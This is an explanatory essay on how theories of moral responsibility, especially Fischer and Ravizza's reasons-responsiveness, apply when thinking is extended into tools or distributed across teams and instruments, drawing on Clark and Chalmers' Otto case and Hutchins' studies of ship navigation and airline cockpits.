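# Extended and Distributed Cognition and Moral Responsibility for Actions Shared by Humans and Machines

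## What is a reasons-responsive mechanism, and why does its boundary matter?

Moral responsibility makes it fitting to praise, blame, thank or resent a person for something she did. Most philosophers who study it agree on at least two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* calls the control condition and the epistemic condition. The person must have had the right sort of control over what she did, and she must have known certain things, such as what she was doing and which moral reasons bore on it. A person lacks that control if a stranger shoves her into a shop display, and a nurse may lack the knowledge if she injects a patient from a mislabelled vial.

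Theories of control mostly describe one person acting on her own deliberation, but much human action doesn't fit that description. Pilots fly with autopilots, and doctors read scans that software has already marked up. Since the 1990s, some philosophers and cognitive scientists have also argued that thinking can extend beyond the head. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that it can include notebooks and similar tools. Edwin Hutchins described a ship's navigation team, with its charts and instruments, as one system that works out where the ship is. If they are right, the process that leads to an action may include machines, and anyone who bases responsibility on that process needs to account for them.

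This question arises most directly from the theory in John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. Its central idea is that responsibility depends on how an act actually came about. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, meaning they think people can be responsible for what they do even if earlier causes determined every act. The theory has also been used outside the free will debate. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) uses it as the basis for an account of human control over weapons and self-driving cars.

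### Control without alternatives

Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, explains the idea with a driver who intentionally guides her car to the right and could have guided it to the left. Fischer calls the guiding "guidance control" and the power to do something else "regulative control". Now suppose the steering has a fault she doesn't know about, which would make the car veer right in exactly the same way if she tried to steer any other way. She never tries, and she guides the car just as before, although she could not have made it go left.

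A critic will say that she could still have decided to go left, or tried to. Harry Frankfurt's 1969 examples remove even that possibility. In a version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Zappa is playing the banjo for his own reasons. Unknown to him, a benevolent demon, Jerry Garcia, wants him to play and will manipulate him at the first sign that he won't. No sign appears, so the demon does nothing and Zappa plays. He could not have done anything else, yet he seems to have played of his own free will, since the demon contributed nothing.

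Some philosophers reply that Frank still had one alternative, which was to give the tell-tale sign. Fischer thinks this "flicker of freedom" is too slight to matter to responsibility. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (2006), he argues roughly as follows. Suppose an agent has no alternatives at all, and grant for the sake of argument that this makes him not responsible. Now add the possibility that he blushes involuntarily and so triggers an intervention. Fischer finds it very implausible that this addition could make the agent responsible, though he concedes that he has no decisive argument. Carl Ginet still holds that nobody is responsible for what she could not have avoided.

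The banjo case also led Fischer to test whether the process in the agent that actually produced an act responds to reasons, rather than whether the agent does. He and Ravizza call this process the mechanism. We can't say that Frank played freely because he would have stopped for a good reason, since the demon would have prevented it. If Jimi Hendrix had walked in and asked him to play electric guitar, the demon would have intervened when Frank began to waver, and Frank would have kept playing the banjo. But the mechanism that actually produced his playing was ordinary practical reasoning, and manipulation by the demon would have been a different mechanism. With the same ordinary reasoning and no demon, Frank would have switched to guitar when Hendrix asked, so the mechanism was responsive to reasons.

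Fischer (2012), in *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention*, calls this an "actual-sequence" model. It uses claims about what would have happened in other circumstances only to describe the process that actually ran, much as saying that a dry sugar lump would dissolve in water describes the lump as it is. It doesn't matter whether Frank himself could have reached those other circumstances.

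### The definition

A person has guidance control of an action, on this theory, exactly when the action comes from a mechanism that is her own and is moderately reasons-responsive. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, take the definition of moderate responsiveness apart, and it has two components:

- **Receptivity** is recognising reasons. There must be possible scenarios in which the same kind of mechanism operates, the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, and she recognises it. Together these scenarios must form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral ones.
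- **Reactivity** is acting on reasons. There must be at least one possible scenario in which the same kind of mechanism operates, the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and she does otherwise for that reason. It need not be a moral reason.

The demand for a pattern excludes people who recognize reasons erratically. Suppose someone buys a concert ticket for $50. She would have recognized a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it, but not a price of $6 million, and she can't explain the difference. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that she is not responsible even for the $50 purchase.

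Fischer and Ravizza require much more of a mechanism's ability to recognise reasons than of its ability to act on them, because people sometimes knowingly do wrong. These people see a sufficient reason to stop and carry on anyway. If responsibility required their mechanism to act on every such reason, they would be excused for the very thing they are blamed for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* illustrates this with Matilda, who is enjoying a waltz so much that she won't leave it to help her injured mother, though she admits that she ought to. She would stop for $1,000 or more, and that is enough for her mechanism to count as responsive. Fischer and Ravizza defend this weak requirement by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", so that a mechanism able to react to one sufficient reason can react to any. Many commentators reject the claim, and Fischer has since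 argued that the theory can survive without it.

Todd and Tognazzini also find a problem with receptivity. Their Tony recognises everyone's pain as a reason not to slap them, except for one person's, and he slaps that person. His mechanism recognises plenty of reasons and can act on them, so by the definition he has guidance control, yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognise. Fischer and Ravizza could answer that such an odd pattern is not an understandable one, but then Tony would also escape responsibility for slapping Jessica, whose pain he does recognise. The objection looks sound, because a mechanism can generally work well and still fail to recognise the one reason that counts. Todd and Tognazzini propose to add that the agent must be able to recognise the reason actually present.

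The ownership condition deals with manipulation. If a neurosurgeon secretly installed a perfectly reasons-responsive mechanism in someone, few would hold the victim responsible for the resulting actions. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, a person makes a kind of mechanism her own by "taking responsibility" for it, which has three parts. She sees herself as the source of her behaviour, in that her choices and actions have effects in the world. She accepts that she is a fair target, in certain contexts, of what P. F. Strawson called the reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. And she bases these views of herself on the evidence in an appropriate way. People normally take responsibility in this sense as they grow up, and they don't have to do it again for each act.

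The acceptance of blame is the most doubtful of the three requirements. Alfred Mele imagined Phil, a philosopher who has argued himself out of believing in moral responsibility but otherwise lives and chooses like anyone else. Taken literally, the theory implies that Phil is responsible for nothing. Fischer has said that he would consider dropping this requirement. How any of this would apply to a mechanism that includes a machine is a further question.

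### Two people who stay indoors

Suppose someone lies hurt in the street and a passer-by could help without serious risk. One neighbour sees this from her window and goes back to the television. The man next door also sees that he ought to help, but his agoraphobia is so severe that nothing could get him through the door. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also use agoraphobia as an example.

We can test the woman's mechanism by holding her ordinary deliberation fixed and changing the reasons. She would go out if the person in the street were her son, and probably if the reward were large enough. Her mechanism lets her recognise reasons and act on them, so provided that it is her own, she had guidance control when she stayed in. If we hold the man's fear-driven process fixed and change the reasons, he recognises every reason but still stays in. He is not responsible for staying in, unless he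 is somehow responsible for having the phobia.

Philosophers more often use the example of a drug addict whose urge no reason could overcome, but real addicts don't fit this description well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people with addictions avoid using when a police officer is standing by, and that modest incentives can get them to abstain. Such an urge is best treated as a hypothetical extreme.

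Mele's example of Fred is a borderline case. Fred's agoraphobia has kept him in his house for ten years, and he even missed his daughter's wedding because of it, but he would leave to escape a raging fire. *Replies* (Fischer and Ravizza 2000) concludes that Fred is morally responsible for staying home, because his urges are strong but not irresistible, though he is probably not blameworthy. Responsibility in Fischer and Ravizza's sense only makes him a candidate for blame. Fischer later said he was open to a stricter reactivity condition, under which Fred would not be responsible at all.

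Fred can be compared with Brown, an example from the 1998 book, who is addicted to a very pleasant drug called Plezu. Brown resists the drug only when an unusually strong reason gives him a burst of extra energy or focus. Fischer and Ravizza say that this burst brings a *different* mechanism into play, so his resistance shows nothing about the mechanism he usually acts on. But a fire might well give Fred a burst of energy that a wedding invitation does not. If it does, and if Brown's case is the model, then the fire scenario no longer counts and Fred is not responsible after all. The facts about Fred are the same either way, so the verdict depends on whether the mechanism he acts on when he runs from the fire is the same one he acted on when he missed the wedding.

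### What to hold fixed

Every case so far has the same dependence, because the test always holds the mechanism fixed while the reasons vary. Even the banjo case could get the opposite verdict if we counted the waiting demon as part of the mechanism. With Frank and the demon held fixed together, the pair would produce banjo music whatever Hendrix asked for. Nobody is tempted to include the demon, since he did nothing, but excluding him is a judgement about where the mechanism ends, and the theory cannot be applied to any case without one.

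Fischer and Ravizza offer no general rule for deciding whether two mechanisms are the same. Fischer says that by "mechanism" he means, roughly, "way", that he does not mean to reify anything, and that he assumes people have intuitions at least about clear cases of same and different mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says they have "no principled basis for mechanism individuation".

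Ishtiyaque Haji would hold fixed the desire that moves the agent, the motivations behind it, and her scheme of values. That helps with Brown but not with machines, because everything on Haji's list belongs to a person's psychology. A machine could be included only if a person's psychology can extend into it, which is in dispute. Ginet would drop mechanisms and ask about "the agent as he actually was". Fischer replies that one would then need a rule for telling the agent as he was from the agent as he would have been. Carolina Sartorio also does without mechanisms. She looks at the actual causes of the act and counts absences among them, such as the absence of any request from Hendrix.

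Intuition works well enough for most cases in this literature because they concern a single person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that Fischer and Ravizza mainly have in mind mechanisms within one human mind or brain. Fischer and Ravizza do include the outside world in their theory, as the path from a bodily movement to its result, but they treat that path as a separate stage.

A pharmacist checks prescriptions with a program that warns of dangerous drug combinations. A fault has left the program stuck on "safe", and she dispenses a combination that harms a patient. On a *narrow boundary*, the mechanism lies inside the pharmacist and the program is part of her surroundings. If her judgement stayed the same but the screen showed a warning, she would stop, so her mechanism is responsive. On a *wide boundary*, the mechanism includes the stuck program. If both stayed the same and only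 the drugs varied, the screen would show "safe" and she would dispense even the deadliest combination. This larger mechanism may still respond to other things, such as a patient who mentions an allergy, but like Tony it does not respond to the reason that mattered. Her ignorance of the fault may excuse her on either boundary, since knowledge is a separate condition, but the finding about control depends on which boundary is used, even though the facts of the case are the same.

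Frank's demon was easy to leave out of the mechanism because he did nothing, but the pharmacist's program did part of the work. To test whether the mechanism responds to reasons, we have to decide whether to hold a machine like that fixed, as part of the mechanism, or vary it, as part of the circumstances.

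## When does a tool count as part of a person's thinking?

The pharmacist's program contributed to the harm, but so did the electricity supply, which we wouldn't call part of her thinking. To count the program as part of the mechanism she acted from, we need a way to distinguish the parts of a thought process from things that only support it. In the best-known proposal, *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers argue that a tool can be part of a person's thinking in the same sense as a region of her brain, a view known as extended cognition.

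### Turning a shape

Clark and Chalmers start with three people who look at shapes on a computer screen and judge whether each would fit into a socket. The first person has to rotate the shape in her imagination. The second can do the same or press a button that rotates the image on the screen, which is quicker. The third lives in the future and has a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. She too can choose between the implant and her ordinary imagination.

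The third person's implant seems to be part of her thinking, yet it performs the same sort of computation as the second person's computer. The only obvious difference is that the implant is inside her skull. Clark and Chalmers say we can't appeal to that difference, because whether thinking stops at the skull is what is in dispute. *Memento's Revenge*, Clark's later reply to critics, adds a Martian who has the same fast machinery from birth. Clark thinks nobody would hesitate to call what the Martian does mental rotation.

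In the video game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into a wall at the bottom of the screen. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that turning a shape through 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while turning it in the head takes about 1,000. They also found that players often turn a shape to see whether it fits, not just to position it. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, one that changes the world to make thinking easier. By contrast, someone who fills a hole in a dam with cement wants only the physical change.

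Clark and Chalmers generalise from such cases with what became known as the parity principle. They claim that if, while someone is doing a task, a part of the world works as a process that, "were it done in the head, we would have no hesitation in" calling part of her thinking, then that part of the world is part of her thinking.

As Wheeler explains in *Breaking the Waves*, we begin with the person and her tool, imagine the tool's contribution moved into her head with its workings unchanged, and ask whether we would then count it as part of her thinking. If we would, its actual location shouldn't count against it. The tool doesn't have to work the way brains do, and no real brain has to contain anything like it, though the test is easily misread as requiring tools to work like brains.

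Clark and Chalmers say that in all such cases the person and the tool affect each other, forming a "coupled system", and together govern what she does. Taking the tool away makes her do worse, just as removing part of her brain would. Their everyday example is a Scrabble player who shuffles her tiles until she sees a word, and they count the shuffling as part of her thought.

In a coupled system, we can keep everything inside the person the same, change the tool, and get quite different behaviour. This is true of the pharmacist. If we draw the boundary of her thinking narrowly, her readiness to stop at a warning shows that her own judgement is responsive. Clark and Chalmers would treat the same kind of fact as a sign that the screen is part of the process. Her behaviour depends on the program, but this fits both views, so we can't use it to decide where the process ends.

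### Otto and Inga

One objection to counting buttons and calculators as part of a person's thinking is that she doesn't always have them with her, whereas she takes her brain everywhere. Clark and Chalmers have some sympathy with this objection, but they think what matters is whether a resource is available when the person needs it. An engineer who always has a slide rule on his belt can rely on it about as much as on his own arithmetic. Brains are not perfectly reliable either, since people lose some of their abilities when they are asleep or drunk.

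Clark and Chalmers's second main example has this sort of reliability. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook everywhere to write down what he learns and look up what he needs. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address, and goes. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, because the entry did for him what memory did for her. They add a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. Twin Otto believes that the museum is on 51st Street, and he walks there.

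They list four features of the case that make it reasonable to speak of a belief:

1. The notebook is a constant in Otto's life, and he rarely acts without consulting it where it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

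Clark and Chalmers are unsure about the fourth condition, since people might also acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. Other writers call these the "trust and glue" conditions. Clark later keeps only the first three and applies them to other cases. The implant meets them, but a book in his home library does not. Other people usually don't meet them either, though a very close partner might. Google on a phone doesn't, because users don't automatically endorse what they find. Clark reached this conclusion long before chatbots were widely used.

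The most common objection to the example is that Otto at first believed only that the address was in his notebook, and formed a belief about the street when he read it. Clark answers that we could equally describe Inga as believing that her memory held the address and then consulting it. Nobody does, because she uses her memory without having any beliefs about it. Clark says Otto is so used to his notebook that he uses it in the same way. This answer seems right for Otto, but it applies only to people who are as practised with their tools as he is.

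Kim Sterelny raised a more serious difference: other people can interfere with a notebook. Because others may want to deceive us, we have developed ways of checking what reaches us through the senses. Signals between parts of one body need much less checking. Clark accepts this and uses it as a test. The less a person guards against deception through some channel, the more that channel resembles an internal one. By this test, if Otto noticed that someone was tampering with his notebook and grew cautious, the notebook would stop being part of his mind.

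Under the trust condition, Otto could lose part of his mind by becoming more careful about trusting his notebook, and a gullible user qualifies more easily than a vigilant one. That may be acceptable in an account of belief, since people don't normally question their own memories. It seems less acceptable if the same condition is meant to help show when someone is in control of what she does.

### A process or a belief

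The rotation cases support the conclusion that a process can run partly outside the head, while Otto's case supports the conclusion that a standing belief, which he has even when he isn't thinking about it, can exist partly on paper. Clark and Chalmers distinguish these conclusions, saying that everything they argue before introducing Otto is compatible with all beliefs, desires and experiences being in the brain.

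Someone could consistently accept that cognitive processes can extend into tools and deny that beliefs can. When a customer borrows a waiter's calculator to split a bill, the calculator may be part of her thinking for a minute, but it holds none of her standing beliefs.

Later writers often don't distinguish extended mind from extended cognition. Clark and Chalmers introduced the trust-and-glue conditions to explain why Otto has a *belief*. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark uses them to decide what belongs to a person's cognitive system in general, and Heersmink (2014), in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, also presents them as conditions on any kind of cognitive extension. By that standard, the Tetris button might not qualify, even though it was the original example, because people don't carry the console around all day. Wheeler treats "mind" and "cognition"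 as interchangeable because cognitive scientists normally do.

The difference between the claim about processes and the claim about standing beliefs matters for questions about responsibility. A mechanism is a process, so the claim about processes is the one that could make a tool part of a mechanism, and it could hold even for a tool that someone uses only once. The claim about standing beliefs bears more directly on what a person knew.

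### Helping thought or being part of it

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to infer that a thing is part of a person's thinking because it interacts closely with that person. In the joke that opens the paper, Clark is asked why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and he answers that it was coupled to the mathematician. The same inference fails for nerves, which interact closely with the muscles they control but are not parts of them.

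Zed Adams (not Fred Adams, Aizawa's co-author) and Maher reply in *Cognitive Spread* that nobody makes this inference. They say the actual claim is that the person and the tool are both parts of a third thing. On an old steam engine, for example, spinning weights control the throttle valve. The weights are not part of the valve, but both are parts of the engine's governor.

Adams and Maher also think the pencil in the joke is a badly chosen example. A mathematician who writes "2 + 2 = 4" has already worked out the answer and is only recording it. But someone who multiplies two eight-digit numbers on paper gets to the answer partly through the positions of the numerals she writes.

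This answers the charge of fallacy, but as Adams and Maher themselves point out, it doesn't explain what makes some coupled systems cognitive when others are not. A bungee jumper and his cord are tightly coupled, and we can't explain how either moves without mentioning the other, but none of his thinking takes place in the cord.

Adams and Aizawa also ask for a criterion that separates cognitive processes from others, which they call a "mark of the cognitive". They propose that cognition consists of certain kinds of causal process that involve non-derived content. A stop sign has derived content because it means "stop" only by agreement, whereas a thought about a tree doesn't get its meaning that way. They also appeal to regularities that psychologists have found in human memory, such as people's tendency to remember the first and last items on a list best. Otto's notebook doesn't show this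 pattern. They allow that processes outside the brain could in principle be cognitive, but they think the evidence shows that none are.

Clark replies that people can think with mental images of Venn diagrams, whose meaning is conventional, so derived content can play a part in thinking. Adams and Aizawa answer that convention fixes what circles on paper mean, but this doesn't mean it also fixes what a mental image of them means. They seem to be right about that. But they also say they never required every part of a cognitive process to have non-derived content, and this helps Clark more than they allow. The process he has in mind includes Otto's brain as well as the notebook, so it has plenty of non-derived content.

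The argument from psychological regularities is harder to assess. Clark suspects that processes inside the head differ as much from one another as from processes that involve tools. If so, a rule strict enough to exclude notebooks might also exclude parts of the brain. Adams and Aizawa respond that he has not identified any interesting regularity that covers both brains and tools. Radios and DVD players process information, but not in the way that lets a brain recognise faces or understand language.

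Neither side has a mark of the cognitive that the other accepts, and Adams and Aizawa concede that psychologists have no established theory of what cognition is. Wheeler, who is sympathetic to extended cognition, thinks its defenders need a mark as much as its critics do. The parity principle depends on what we would readily call cognitive, and he suspects that common sense already places the mind inside the head. For example, if creationists stole the notebook in which Darwin sketched his tree of life, people might be appalled, but not because they thought the thieves had taken part of Darwin's mind.

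According to Wheeler, Clark distrusts the search for a scientific criterion for what counts as thinking, because scientists would derive it from studies of brains and so bias it towards brains. Wheeler argues that a criterion derived this way need not confine thinking to the brain. His example is Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's proposal that a system can be intelligent by combining and manipulating symbols according to rules. They meant it as an account of what brains do, but it could also fit a brain working with symbols on paper. Wheeler doesn't claim that the proposal is true.

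For now, the parity principle rests on intuitions about what counts as thinking, much as Fischer relies on intuitions about when two mechanisms are the same. Using the principle to decide where a mechanism ends therefore replaces one set of disputed intuitions with another.

### The embedded alternative

A critic can also accept all the facts about how people use tools and still deny that the tools are part of their thinking. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, disputes the claim that cognitive processing literally extends into a person's surroundings. According to the rival view, embedded cognition, thinking stays inside the person however much tools influence and support it. Wheeler illustrates the difference with someone who solves a jigsaw by picking up and moving the pieces. On the extended view, the pieces are part of her thinking, whereas on the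 embedded view they only help it.

Clark and Chalmers prefer the extended view because they think it gives simpler explanations. It is cumbersome to describe the Scrabble player as a brain that receives a long series of inputs and produces a long series of movements, and nobody would describe the same process that way if it happened entirely in her head.

This consideration is fairly weak, because a longer description can still be the correct one. The Tetris figures don't help either, because both sides can agree that the button saves about 700 milliseconds and that players use it to work out what fits. It is hard to think of an experiment for which the two views by themselves predict different results. Wheeler thinks that cognitive science should assume by default that thinking happens in the head, because that view has a record of success, and that researchers should give it up only if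 the data, better explanations or a good philosophical argument force them to. If he is right about the burden of proof, the parity principle hasn't met it.

### Too much mind

If a notebook can be part of someone's mind, many other things might be too, a worry philosophers call "cognitive bloat". John Haugeland, an early defender of extended cognition, counted even a road as part of the system that finds the way. He described getting from Berkeley to San Jose by picking the right road, staying on it, and getting off at the end, with the road taking the place of a memorised map. Many people will think that something has gone wrong by this point and will want to know what rules out the phone directory or the internet.

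The trust-and-glue conditions exclude most tools, but it is hard to justify drawing the line exactly there. In *Extended cognition and constitution*, Kirchhoff argues that parity arguments lead either to counting too much as cognition or to a deadlock over how finely to describe a process's role. For example, if we describe memory roughly, as stored information that guides what a person does, Otto's notebook counts as memory, and so may a lot else. If we describe it in detail, as something that blends with other memories and changes with a person's mood, the notebook doesn't count. Clark prefers the rough description but admits that he doesn't see how to argue the point further with anyone whose intuitions differ.

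### From parity to degrees of integration

The differences between notebooks and memories are a problem for the case for extended cognition only if that case depends on similarity. Richard Menary and John Sutton don't think it should. An entry in a notebook stays as its owner wrote it, which makes a notebook useful even to someone with an excellent memory. Sutton's complementarity principle is that the inner and outer parts of a system can work quite differently and still contribute jointly to flexible thinking and action. Menary puts more weight on skill. People learn to manipulate written symbols according to rules, and this changes what they can do.

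Complementarity describes how people use tools better than parity does, but it is a weaker argument for extended cognition. The parity principle at least has the form of a test, since a process that would count as cognitive inside the head also counts outside it. Heersmink points out that complementarity is not a test of this kind, and that making it one would bring back the problem of bloat, because so many things complement the brain. Wheeler adds that the more the inner and outer parts differ, the easier it is for a defender of embedded cognition to say that only the inner parts are cognitive.

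Heersmink describes eight dimensions along which a person and a tool can be more or less closely integrated, rather than seeking a sharp line. His examples include notebooks, road signs and ordinary maps. Another example could be a map that its owner has personalised. A country vet might have driven around the same district for fifteen years with a paper map on which she has marked the lanes that flood, the gates that farmers lock and the yards with loose dogs.

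| Dimension | Otto's notebook | A road sign | The vet's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow (which way information moves, and how much) | Two-way: he writes, and later reads | One-way, from the sign to the driver | One-way from the printed map, two-way for her own marks |
| Reliability (access when needed) | He always has it with him | Only at its own junction | In the car on every visit |
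| Durability (how lasting the relationship is) | Long-lasting | A few seconds, perhaps repeated daily | Fifteen years |
| Trust | High, since he wrote the entries | High, since everyone relies on such signs | High for both print and marks |
| Procedural transparency (use without attention to how) | High | High for experienced drivers | High after practice |
| Informational transparency (ease of understanding) | High for Otto | High for anyone who knows the conventions | High for her, lower for a stranger |
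| Individualisation (fit to one user) | Very high, with his routines built around it | None | High |
| Transformation (change in the user's abilities, or in the tool) | High: it reshapes his habits | Slight | High: she learns the district from it |

The notebook and the vet's map rate similarly, which seems right. The road sign matches them on trust and on both kinds of transparency, because drivers believe it at a glance and hardly notice that they are reading. If those features were enough, every signpost would be part of the mind of every driver who passed it. The sign has no lasting relationship with any particular driver and is not adjusted to her.

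Even Otto doesn't get the top score for information flow. Heersmink reserves that for cases like writing an essay, where each sentence on the page affects what the writer thinks of next. (With several people and several instruments, as on Hutchins' ships, information moves in many directions at once.)

We can't just add up the scores, however. After enough years, the vet may know the lanes so well that she leaves the map in the glovebox. Heersmink counts this kind of learning as transformation, which is supposed to indicate close integration, but she now relies on the map less than she did in her first year. He also declines to rank the dimensions by importance. In a later paper, *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality* (2016), he says that the paradigm cases are clear but that there is no clear tipping point between them. Treating integration as a matter of degree is a sensible way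 to compare tools, but it is awkward for the test of reasons-responsiveness, because there is no obvious way to hold a map partly fixed.

### What Otto's notebook leaves open

Clark and Chalmers end by suggesting that if people's minds include parts of their surroundings, tampering with those surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as tampering with the people themselves. On this view, burning Otto's notebook would be closer to injuring him than to damaging his property. This suggestion concerns what other people owe Otto and leaves open what he is responsible for. Neil Levy later developed an ethical version of the parity principle.

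Counting the notebook as part of Otto's thinking does not make it a thinker. Heersmink stresses that the notebook itself has no beliefs, and that a tool can be part of a cognitive system without being an agent. The parity principle therefore makes the notebook, at most, part of a process that leads to Otto's actions.

Suppose Twin Otto, whose notebook wrongly puts the museum on 51st Street, gives a visitor that address and she misses an appointment at the museum. If Clark and Chalmers are right, he passed on a false belief of his own, as Inga might have done if she had misremembered. Before blaming Inga for such a mistake, we would ask whether she had any reason to doubt her memory and whether she could easily have checked it. If Twin Otto's notebook has the same standing as Inga's memory, we have to ask the same questions about him.

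## What do ship navigation and airline cockpits show about thinking shared across people and instruments?

Only Otto wrote in his notebook or used it, so if it was part of anyone's thinking, it was part of his. On the bridge of a large ship entering harbour, several people read different instruments and pass on the readings, and someone uses them to plot the ship's position on a chart that some of the others can't see. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist and anthropologist, treats such a group and its equipment as one system that processes information, an approach he calls distributed cognition.

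In November 1980, Hutchins was on a US Navy ship to study its engine crew. After most of a week below the water line, he went up to the bridge for his last few hours aboard and found the navigation team more interesting than the engines. As he recounts in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he began studying navigation in earnest in 1984, when he worked for a Navy research laboratory and already had experience as a racing-yacht navigator. He planned to study how individuals think at work, but after his first study period at sea he decided that the important thing was how the thinking was spread across the team.

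The book is set mainly on a helicopter carrier that he calls the *Palau*, a pseudonym. He transcribed the crew's conversations from audio recordings. Seifert and Hutchins describe the wider fieldwork in *Learning from Error*. They watched teams on several ships during real operations, with audio recordings from two ships and video from another. Studies like these can show in great detail how a team works, but they cover a few crews in one navy doing one kind of task.

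### One position fix

In open water, one person usually navigates alone. Near land, navigators need the ship's position so often that the work can be too much for one person, and a team takes over. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe a team of up to ten people on the *Palau* who normally repeated the whole procedure for finding the ship's position every three minutes.

The procedure relies on bearings. A landmark's bearing is its direction from the ship, measured in degrees clockwise from north. A single fix goes like this:

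1. The team chooses three landmarks on shore that also appear on the chart.
2. At an agreed moment, two operators, one on each side of the ship, point telescopic sights at the landmarks. Each sight combines the view with a scale driven by the gyrocompass, an instrument that finds true north, so the operator can read off a bearing.
3. The operators report the bearings over an intercom to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
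4. The plotter sets each bearing on a tool like a protractor and draws a line on the chart through the matching landmark. The ship should lie somewhere along that line.
5. Two lines would be enough to give a position, but the plotter draws three. They rarely meet exactly at a point, so they form a small triangle, and the ship should be in or near it.
6. The plotter then uses the ship's heading and speed to estimate where it will be at the next fix.

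Meanwhile, another team member measures the water's depth, and others compare the result with radar and other instruments. No one is aware of everything going on.

Hutchins describes this as the movement of a representation through different media. A direction in space becomes a number on a scale, then spoken digits, then an entry in the log, and then a pencil line. The person at each step has a fairly simple task, often of a different kind from the one before. An operator can report "one three five" without thinking about which way that is, but the plotter has to turn the digits back into a direction.

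Dividing the work this way has a drawback. Seifert and Hutchins found that operators often acted as "meter readers" and reported bearings that they could have recognised as implausible if they had thought about the directions. The plotter, who received the bearings next, was in a better position to notice a mistake because a wrong bearing makes the plotted triangle larger.

Seifert and Hutchins were surprised by how many errors the teams made. The errors weren't apparent from the final positions because team members caught and corrected virtually all of them. The triangle was only part of the reason. Sailors usually started with the simplest jobs, such as taking bearings, and moved on to jobs that used the results, so the person who received a bad reading had generally once done the job that produced it and had a good idea of what might have gone wrong. Team members also watched and overheard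 each other, and seemed to take responsibility for any part of the process they could help with.

In one case, a ship was directly west of its harbour at noon and had to be back by four o'clock. A novice had to work out how much further west it could go. He measured how far the ship travelled in an hour and marked off four of those lengths from the harbour. A more experienced man who was watching pointed out that the ship couldn't reach that point and return in time, because the novice had forgotten the time needed to get there. If the harbour were one hour away, for example, the ship would have three spare hours and could sail west for half of them, leaving two and a half hours for the journey back.

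These error rates are the best evidence in the ship studies that a group can have a cognitive property that its members lack. The team was much more reliable than the people in it, and we couldn't have predicted this by testing each sailor separately. The team's reliability depended on who could see whose work, and on the extra line on the chart. Some ships also appointed an evaluator, who took no part in the calculations and only looked for mistakes. With one fewer person calculating, the team might make more errors, but it could expect to catch more of them.

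### After the gyrocompass failed

The usual procedure broke down when the *Palau* was entering harbour and an engineering failure disabled the gyrocompass. The operators could still see the landmarks, but they could now measure only relative bearings, which are angles from the ship's bow. To plot these on a chart, the team had to convert them into true bearings with the help of a magnetic compass:

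*true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation*

Deviation is the compass error caused by the ship's metal, and it changes with the ship's heading. Variation is the difference between magnetic north and true north at the ship's location. Suppose a lighthouse is 40 degrees to the right of the bow, the compass heading is 350 degrees, the deviation is 2 degrees and the variation is 14 degrees. These add up to 406 degrees, and subtracting a full circle of 360 gives a true bearing of 46 degrees.

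Each bearing takes three additions, so a fix with three landmarks takes nine. But the last three terms are the same for every landmark if the ship keeps its heading. Someone can add them once, with two additions, and then add each relative bearing to the result, for a total of five additions. The team can also divide the work in many ways. One person might do part of a sum and hand the rest to someone else. Nobody had told the team which arrangement to use, and they had to do the work while the ship was moving.

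Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, reports that the team searched rather chaotically before it settled into a stable way of working. In hindsight, the result looked like something a good designer might have produced. Some of it came from conscious reflection, but the division of labour arose without it, as individuals adapted to what seemed to be the demands of their own part of the job. If one man passes on a half-finished sum, for instance, the next man's task changes, and his response changes the first man's task in turn.

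Hutchins concludes that the solution was "discovered by the organization itself" before any of the participants discovered it. The observation is convincing, but "discovered" may be too strong. People who take the shortest way across a lawn eventually wear a good path that none of them planned, and we wouldn't normally say that the walkers as a group had discovered it. The sailors' case differs because they arrived at a method of calculation. Still, Hutchins describes a useful result that no individual intended, and we can accept that without supposing that the team had an insight of its own.

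The case is a problem for anyone who tries to trace every feature of a system to a person. No one designed the new arrangement, so if it had contained a flaw, there would have been no designer to ask about it.

### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

In the late 1980s Hutchins moved from studying ships to studying airliners. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* draws on more than 100 flights that he observed from the cockpit. It describes how the two pilots of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet, prepare to land. He based this simplified account of the standard procedure on an airline's operations manual because he thought transcripts from real flights would overwhelm readers with technical detail. He never saw a crew fail to work out and set the landing speeds.

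An airliner's wings suit fast flight. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew extends slats from the front edge of the wing and flaps from the back. These enlarge the wing so it can hold the aircraft up at lower speeds. Each wing setting has a minimum speed, below which the aircraft gets too close to a stall, where the wing stops producing enough lift. A stall near the ground can be fatal. The crew also shouldn't extend the slats and flaps while flying too fast, because the air would put a heavy load on them. The pilots have to match changes in the wing to changes in speed, and the correct speeds depend on the aircraft's weight.

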